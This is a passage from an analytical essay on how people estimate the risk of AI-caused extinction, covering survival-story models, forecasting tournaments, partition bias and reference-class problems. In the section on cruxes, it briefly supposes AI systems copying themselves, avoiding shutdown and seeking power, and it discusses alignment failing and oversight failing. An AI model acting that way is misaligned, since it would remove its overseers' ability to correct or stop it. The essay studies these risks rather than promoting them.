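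Vredenburgh argued that the model also leaves out some ways for things to go badly. People might survive with welfare so low that the result is as bad as extinction, or many moderately capable systems could gradually make society fragile, much as banks weakened the financial system before the 2008 crisis. A technical plateau might not protect anyone from that gradual decline. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their definition omitted very low welfare, but thought their model could handle slow disasters because a technical plateau requires AI to stay too weak to destroy humanity even over a long period.

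Other critics disputed how likely particular stories were. Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues answered that deterrence keeps countries at peace but may fail when one side is vastly more powerful. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger over rapid automation could lead to a ban. The reply was that such anger has usually delayed new machines rather than stopped them, as when the Luddites opposed textile machinery in England.

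### Dividing a step and adding a catch-all

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, showed that an undecided person can get a different answer from the same four stories by dividing one of them. He reasoned that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He therefore divided oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gave each half of the original 50%. By the time the calculation reaches oversight, alignment has already failed. That rules out the methods that need it, leaving oversight with a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure. The risk is now

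0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but 9.4% is 50% higher than 6.25%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, which the earlier failure of the cultural plateau also rules out. That leaves only a third of the original 50% chance that oversight works, so oversight fails 83% of the time and the risk is 10.4%.

The increase depends on an assumption about the methods that don't need aligned AI. In 100 hypothetical cases where both plateaus have failed, alignment works in 50 and these methods work in 25. If the methods work equally often with and without alignment, they succeed in 12.5 of the 50 cases where alignment fails, giving Grossi's 25%. But Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as happening only when alignment fails, so all 25 successes fall among those 50 cases. The methods' chance of success when alignment fails is then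 50% again, and the risk returns to 6.25%.

Dividing a step can also lower the estimate. If someone lists three kinds of oversight as separate safeguards and gives each a 50% chance of working even when the others fail, the risk falls to 1.6%. Giving each item an even chance therefore isn't neutral, because the estimate depends on what someone counts as one item.

Cappelen and colleagues had suggested adding a catch-all called "other survival stories" to cover whatever the list didn't name. Grossi gave it a 50% chance, which halves the risk to 3.1%. He then supposed that it contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance. The risk falls to 0.39%, although only the number of unknown stories has changed. Grossi concluded that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a probability or even a range, so any estimate of the risk holds only for an assumed value of the catch-all.

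Dung likewise thinks that a catch-all makes the list logically complete but doesn't help anyone estimate the risk, because people can't judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. This is a real difficulty, but one can still calculate how likely unknown ways to survive would have to be to work. An estimate of 6.25% would fall below 1% only if they had more than an 84% chance of saving humanity after all four known ways had failed. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to keep the estimate above 1%, even without knowing the exact probability.

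An estimate that includes a catch-all for unknown ways to survive should also include one for unknown ways to die. Giving unknown ways to survive a 10% chance lowers the risk from 6.25% to 5.6%. Giving unknown ways to die a 10% chance as well raises it to 15%, because that 10% applies to the 94% of futures in which humanity would otherwise have survived. If the estimate had started at 93.75%, unknown ways to survive would have made the bigger difference. As with the fallback formula, allowing for missed possibilities tends to pull extreme estimates towards the middle.

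Grossi also objected to treating safeguards as a fixed series, since trying one can weaken another. If a ban slowed research but failed to stop powerful AI, people might understand that AI less well and find it harder to oversee. He suggested that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents reduced research and left countries running older, less safe reactors. Someone estimating the probabilities of later steps can account for this, but only if they consider why the earlier steps would have failed.

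### The pull towards equal probabilities

The examples at 50% describe someone with no information, but the list can also influence people who know something about the subject. In five studies reported in 2005, the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities tend towards equal shares for whatever options are listed, which they called partition dependence. They suggested that people start with equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

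Suppose someone believes that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, but the list of options moves their answer a third of the way towards giving each option an equal share. If the list has just catastrophe and survival, they answer 23%. If it has catastrophe and four kinds of survival, they answer 13%. If it has four kinds of catastrophe and one kind of survival, their answers for catastrophe add up to 33%.

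In an argument made of premises, each premise is a choice between true and false, so the same tendency would pull its probability towards 50%. This would lower the estimates of people who find the premises likely and raise the estimates of people who find them unlikely. For example, someone who thinks each of six premises is 90% likely, but writes down 80%, would report a risk of 26% instead of 53%.

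For Carlsmith the two effects would largely cancel, because he puts two of his six premises below 50% and four above it. If all six had been pulled a tenth of the way towards 50%, undoing the pull would raise his estimate only from 5.1% to 5.6%. An equal pull on every premise can't have been stronger than that, because undoing a stronger one would raise his last premise from 95% to more than 100%. This bias therefore explains very little of the gap between his estimate and Soares's 77%.

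## What forecasting studies show about starting points

Carlsmith and Soares used the same list of premises but reached estimates of 5% and 77%. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what divides people in such cases by having people who disagree about AI debate for weeks or months and recording whether their estimates changed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. They forecast dozens of events, first on their own and then in teams, where they read one another's reasons and revised their estimates. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential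 Risks”* summarises the results. The table gives median forecasts for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

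In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The ratios were almost the same, with the experts' median 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. Knowledge about AI doesn't explain higher estimates for nuclear war, so part of each estimate probably comes from a general view of how fragile humanity is, or from a habit of giving larger numbers.

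Forecasters within each group also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) thought this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear that events would soon embarrass them. Strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

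This evidence is suggestive but has another explanation. Two people who follow Bayes' rule will still disagree widely if they started far apart and the arguments they exchange are familiar or weak. Anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet should also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

The tournament was also a poor setting for persuasion. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some who stayed recalled waiting more than a week for replies to their comments, or never getting to know their teammates, most of whom had anonymous usernames. The expert group was also skewed toward effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger. About 42% of experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

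In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk than those who were bad at it. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put extinction from any cause at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors gave lower estimates because they understood their opponents' arguments better, which seems to favour the lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low estimates, someone with a low estimate could score well by assuming that everyone agreed with them, while someone at 30% who did the same would score badly, whether or not either understood the arguments.

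### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

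Two per cent is 1 in 50, so the second answer for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. That gap is far larger than the one between superforecasters and experts. Taken literally, the second answer means the typical respondent thought a given newborn was three times as likely to become president as AI was to wipe out humanity this century. Probably neither answer reflected a settled opinion.

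The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format has no such minimum. But the lightning and newborn examples may also have shown people how small a probability can be, or given them a large number to start from. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the rare examples and ask for a percentage, then give another group more common examples, such as dice rolls and car accidents, and ask for "1 in X".

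Research on how people read probabilities explains only a little of this. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "a 5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20 people". If "1 in 1,000" also sounds more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to say that a risk is tiny will need a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. That would shift answers in the direction the survey found, but it is hard to see how it could shift them 600,000-fold. These studies also concern how people read numbers rather than how they choose them.

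The institute then planned research on better ways to ask for small probabilities. In a comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower answer. This might help people who have never had to distinguish between tiny probabilities. But the researchers would still have to choose which magnitudes to list, and that choice could affect the answers because people tend towards giving equal probabilities to whatever options they see.

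Nobody tried the second format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. One member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. A tenfold change in the experts' answers would exceed the gap between their median and the superforecasters'. A survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), provides some evidence that question format affects experts too. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others asked for its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the researchers answered them differently.

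Participants in the tournament also had a briefing on AI that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Those estimates may have drawn the experts towards their 3%, but they can't explain the gap between the groups by themselves, because superforecasters had the same briefing and ended up at 0.38%.

### Eight weeks of argument

When the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, Scott Alexander and other readers suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them. The institute had already run a second study, on AI risk alone, in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who report the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and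 eleven concerned participants. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work and the median concerned participant spent 31.

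| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but argument was not the only cause. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues had also selected participants for their strong disagreement, and groups selected for extreme answers often move slightly towards the middle when asked again.

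Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. Such disagreements also persist outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for a question that would settle it

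The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views. Concerned participants would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such abilities. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

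This figure is so low partly because a question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides expect different answers to it. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If testers find them, the forecasters will move to 45% and 3%, and if not, to 20% and 0.5%. The gap will be either 42 points or 19.5, and weighting these by their probabilities gives 24 points, the same as today. Other numbers give the same result, because each person's present estimate is the probability-weighted average of the estimates they would hold after each answer.

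Such questions seem to be rare. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. In the collaboration, near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. The two groups' best questions also differed. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal new technologies and in clear demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that resolved one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's view.

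Track records haven't settled the matter either, since *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Slow change and cleverer species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group began from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. The first starting point is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's default of gradual change, and the second is close to the species class that Freitas-Groff weighted most heavily. The groups also differed over how far to trust arguments with many steps, and so over how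 much their estimates depended on the starting point.

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

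The tournament had produced a similar result. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. That was still below the AI experts' estimate of 3%, which they gave without assuming that such AI would arrive.

The collaboration can't show that people's starting points caused their estimates, because it didn't assign the starting points at random. Someone who already found extinction implausible might have cited slow change to explain why. An experiment could test for causation by having some forecasters first read about the history of technology and others about the history of megafauna, then giving everyone the same evidence about AI and comparing their estimates.

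Newer forecasts add to the evidence that people can agree about AI's progress without agreeing about its dangers. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A great deal of doubt would therefore remain even if someone could show which expert had the right starting point.

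In April and May 2026 the panel again rated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, as it had the previous summer. The ten-point scale put electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Superforecasters gave an 8.5% chance that AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, and experts gave 11%. Assuming AGI came this century, the median superforecaster expected it slightly earlier than the median expert, in 2047 rather than 2050.

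If expectations about AI's power explained the disagreement over risk, the two groups should by now be closer on extinction too. The published update has no extinction question, so we can't use it to test this. But although superforecasters now expect more powerful AI, they are not more pessimistic than experts. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

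### Preferences, peers and personality

Two findings from the 2023 collaboration are evidence against the idea that sceptics give low estimates because they tolerate more risk or don't want to slow AI down.

Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. People who give low numbers because they are relaxed about the danger probably wouldn't say this. It is consistent to give a low estimate and still be worried. By the reasoning Reichenbach applied to his friend's train, a precaution is worth taking at 25% if the harm is more than three times as bad as a wasted precaution, and at 1% if it is more than 99 times as bad. Anyone who thinks the deaths of most of humanity are thousands of times worse than a wasted precaution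 will act the same way at either figure. But the remarks quoted here are a few selected ones, and the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%, at which the harm would have to be more than 800 times as bad.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts differed eightfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI but came close to agreeing on where extra money should go. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers to humanity. On a separate question about spending $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second.

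The other finding is that the sceptics gave a median 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. Sceptics who lowered their estimates to make AI look safe would presumably have lowered this one too. A determined defender of the idea that they did so could reply that they had no reason to lower that estimate, because a disaster in the year 2700 calls for no regulation today.

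The near-agreement is also less complete than it looks, because the question both extended the period and added milder outcomes. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100, nearly twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They must have expected most of the harm to come after 2100, to fall short of a permanent collapse, or both.

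Social influence is harder to rule out. In both groups, whether a person's peers would change their minds was one of the most informative questions about that person's future estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that a change of mind among trusted peers is a sign of new evidence, but they acknowledged that people may simply defer to their friends. Their data can't separate the two explanations. Selection would also look much the same as influence, because people already worried about AI may join groups that share the worry.

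Personality may matter as well. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group were more open to new experiences. These hypotheses come from observing 22 people, and experts may miss deadlines simply because they are busy.

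A March 2026 survey shows that a single event can move people who have not yet settled on a view. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long event. Soares argued that superintelligence threatens extinction, then Kestin put counterarguments to him and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

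Familiarity with the subject had made no significant difference to estimates before the event, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. Newcomers may have been learning from arguments that were new to them, or responding to a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic audience. Soares also co-authored the survey, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The lowest answer option was "under 5%", which is too coarse to separate the tournament's typical expert from its typical superforecaster.

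Even if peers or personality shape people's estimates, this would not show that their values do. Someone can pick up a number from colleagues, or lean towards unusual ideas, without preferring one kind of mistake to another. To test whether values influence estimates, researchers could give all forecasters the same evidence, but tell half of them that a high estimate would stop a useful project and the other half that a low estimate would let a dangerous project go ahead. None of these studies varied the consequences of an estimate in this way.

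## Whether epistemic rules can pick the starting point

Even a forecaster who only wants to be accurate has to decide whether to start from the slow pace of most change or from the arrival of a more intelligent species. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for such choices that don't depend on anyone's values. If one of these rules gave a single answer for AI catastrophe, forecasters' motives would no longer matter.

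### Narrow classes and broad ones

Reichenbach told forecasters to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and a mathematical argument supports preferring narrow classes. Suppose a doctor can sort patients into groups but can't tell the patients within a group apart, and so has to assign them all the same chance of dying. Thorn proves in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that the doctor does best by assigning each patient the death rate of the narrowest group they fit into. This holds under every proper scoring rule, meaning every way of grading forecasts that gives people no reason to misreport their beliefs.

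The proof assumes that the doctor knows each group's death rate exactly. With few cases the rate is uncertain, and a broader, less relevant class may give a better estimate. Suppose disaster follows 10% of the innovations that closely resemble AI, but only 2% of all innovations. Someone with records of ten close cases will typically misjudge the 10% by about 9.5 percentage points by chance. Someone with records of 1,000 innovations of every kind will estimate the 2% almost exactly, which is about 8 points too low for AI. The broad class is slightly more accurate here, but the narrow class would be more accurate with 15 close cases. If the broad rate were 7%, the narrow class would need more than 90 cases to be more accurate.

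Accuracy can therefore settle the choice for someone who knows how far off the broad class is. Statisticians can estimate that error when many outcomes are recorded. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the court needed the total amount of heroin for all eight. Multiplying the 427.7 grams by eight did not count as "specific evidence", so the court used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. It could also have used data on all smugglers, or on toll collectors, because Shonubi worked as one. Some scholars would choose between such classes the way statisticians choose between models, by rewarding a close fit to the data and penalising each extra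 characteristic used to achieve it.

That method needs past outcomes to fit a model to. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape the trade-off if they have enough cases and enough detail about each one, but for AI catastrophe there is plenty of detail and no cases. Researchers who estimate whether AI systems are conscious face the same problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) notes that a large class offers more data but may be too broad to be relevant. Because the leading models were changing so quickly, the paper treats the language models of 2024 as a single "system" in its calculation.

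Which forecast counts as more accurate also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 3%. The 0.01% forecast does better on the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The 3% forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which penalises near-zero forecasts much more heavily when the event happens. Both are proper scoring rules, so choosing between them involves a judgement about which errors are worse.

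Narrowness can't rank classes that merely overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* illustrates this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout, and the chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. (These particular numbers actually settle the matter. The scouts and the Canadians made eleven payments between them, but only ten people paid, so Alfred must be the one counted twice. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

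AI resembles Alfred, because it may be the only invention that is also a more intelligent newcomer. Reichenbach thought that nothing follows when two reference classes conflict and nobody has data on their overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, disagrees, but he assumes accurate and precise frequencies for both classes, which nobody has for AI. Where the narrow class has only vague statistics, Thorn would estimate its frequency from the broader class. Wallmann objects that this can produce unreasonable probabilities, and proposes a Bayesian method that uses a "natural prior". This may be an improvement, but the natural prior is itself another starting point.

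### Which differences matter

The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted forecasters to divide a class only by characteristics that change the frequency of the outcome. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes an incident that illustrates this rule. At a Washington club where most attendants and few members were Black, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin, a member, did not. If she had noticed that, his race would have been no further evidence of whether he worked there.

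For AI, the result of applying Salmon's rule depends on which class one starts with. No invention has caused human extinction, so no characteristic of an invention has made a difference to how often that happens. The rule would therefore keep gunpowder, engineered viruses and forks in the same class. If one starts instead with newcomers of every kind, including species, the record contains many extinctions, and the newcomer's intelligence may turn out to affect how often they happen.

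The LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends looking for a shared causal structure instead. But the two camps disagree about the causes, especially about whether people could correct a powerful AI as they correct a faulty product. They can use the rule to decide what to investigate, but they can't use it to choose a reference class until they know the answer.

### What a good record proves

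Another approach is to judge a reference class by how well it has predicted outcomes. The best-known application is in construction, where planners use the cost overruns of comparable projects to decide how much to add to their own budget. If a fifth of past railways overran by more than half, a planner willing to accept a one in five chance of overspending adds 50%. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. The American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005, as Flyvbjerg recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. However, Park, in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, asks whether the British rule has delivered its promised success, given that the method was meant to correct honest mistakes and politics also affects public project budgets.

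A long record deserves trust. Höltgen calculates that a forecasting method whose probabilities are off by 20 points on average would look accurate to within 5 points in fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 forecasts. But this result applies only to new cases that we can regard as drawn from the same population as the old ones. Another railway plausibly qualifies, but for AI catastrophe, someone would first have to show that the record comes from the right population, which is the original problem.

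A past record also becomes an unreliable guide when the causes behind it change. *Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of processor speeds, which rose steadily for decades but stopped rising in about 2004 because chips ran too hot. The post presents this as something an engineer could have foreseen but someone extrapolating the trend could not. A researcher who later checked the industry's own forecasts reported in the comments that they had identified the physical problems well in advance and dated them accurately. But their speed targets stayed far too high even after 2004, and the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop. In this case, knowing the causes helped forecasters anticipate the problems but not their effect on speed.

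Hanson's looser test is whether scholars working on related problems have found a category useful. It rules out some of the stranger candidates but does not settle the main dispute, because economic historians have found "new technology" useful and ecologists have found "invasive species" useful.

### Pooling several classes

Forecasters can average estimates from several reference classes instead of choosing one. *Multitudinous outside views* includes the saying that hedgehogs know one reference class but foxes consult many hedgehogs. *Combining forecasts* uses this method to estimate the chance that a book stays in the top three of a bestseller list. The largest class, books that were in the top three the week before, resembled the book least. A closer match, books that had been first the week before and in the top eight the week before that, had two members, one of which stayed in the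 top three. The post scores each class out of ten for its size and its resemblance to the case, then weights it by that score.

The table pools a class that implies a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe with one that implies 20%.

| Weight on the 20% class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.11% |

The results differ by a factor of about 90, so pooling hasn't removed the disagreement. People now argue about weights and about the kind of average, which also accounted for most of the spread in Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction. The weights can't come from past accuracy, because no class has a record on this question. They also depend on how people divide the classes. Splitting the 0.1% class into machines, medicines and weapons, then weighting all four classes equally, lowers the arithmetic mean from 10% to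 5%.

It also isn't obvious what a weight on a reference class means. One commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes machine learning research in which textbook Bayesian model averaging did worse than cruder methods because it assumes that exactly one of the models is correct. AI may be partly like a product and partly like a rival species, in which case a 10% weight on a class can't mean a 10% chance that it is the right one.

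Pooling does rule out some positions. Anyone who uses an arithmetic mean and gives the 20% class a weight of 5% can't go below 1% overall. Going below 0.1% requires a weight of less than 0.5%, which takes a lot of confidence that the comparison with species is worthless. A weight of 10% on the low class keeps the estimate below about 90%, however high the estimates from the other classes are. I trust these limits more than any figure between them.

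### Whether any number is justified

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI. One is to point to past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no suitable reference class exists. Another is to use a well-supported theory in place of past cases, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

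Attempts to build one soon run into the problem of an incomplete list of harmful events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple insurance model in which harmful events occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. To use the model, an insurer needs some idea of what the events are, but it is hard to anticipate all the plausible ways AI could cause extreme harm.

That leaves personal judgment, backed by a good track record, but people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor think track records don't help much, because skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI risk. For example, few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections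 who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They add a calculation about rare events, comparing a forecaster who always reports the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million scored forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. They conclude that nobody could ever catch a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

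These numbers are so large because they were calculated for two forecasters answering different questions, where chance differences between the questions outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those help tell the forecasters apart, the ones whose true probability is below 1%. The cautious forecaster's figures imply that about ten of these events will happen, and only about five do. It is easier to catch someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened. Ordinary rare events can therefore be used to detect exaggeration, though a forecaster who passed that test might still be wrong about AI.

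Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up, because the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for something that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, such a forecaster does best by reporting the mean. If someone thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right estimate, the mean is about 0.5%, which is close to the high end but is also the right figure for them to bet on.

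Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words like "negligible". She pointed to the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which had no obvious reference class. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it began, while some news outlets were still saying it wouldn't happen. This is one success, on a question where new evidence arrived every week, so it shows little more than that a clean reference class isn't always necessary.

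Hickman's other example supports using numbers, perhaps more than she intended, because it contains a mistake that nobody could have found if the risk had only been described as "very unlikely". She imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the person's estimate.

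Rejecting every estimate of the risk also doesn't justify a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also write that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which suggests a figure near 0.015%. One reader asked how they could be confident about the effects of policy if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wondered why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer complaints of this kind by saying that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates. That rule assigns the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about AI.

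Another reader pointed out that both sides tend to overlook how much safety work people assume when they estimate the risk. Astronomers can state the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 10% may simply be assuming different amounts of safety work.

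### Uneventful years and simple theories

A more radical objection is that the evidence would not determine a number even for a forecaster with perfect logic and unlimited computing power. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, because every new measurement of an orbit provides evidence about it. For AI, a model in which disaster is coming and a model in which all goes well both predict the uneventful history so far. Each quiet year therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and people keep their priors. The essay claims that this would be true even after a thousand safe years.

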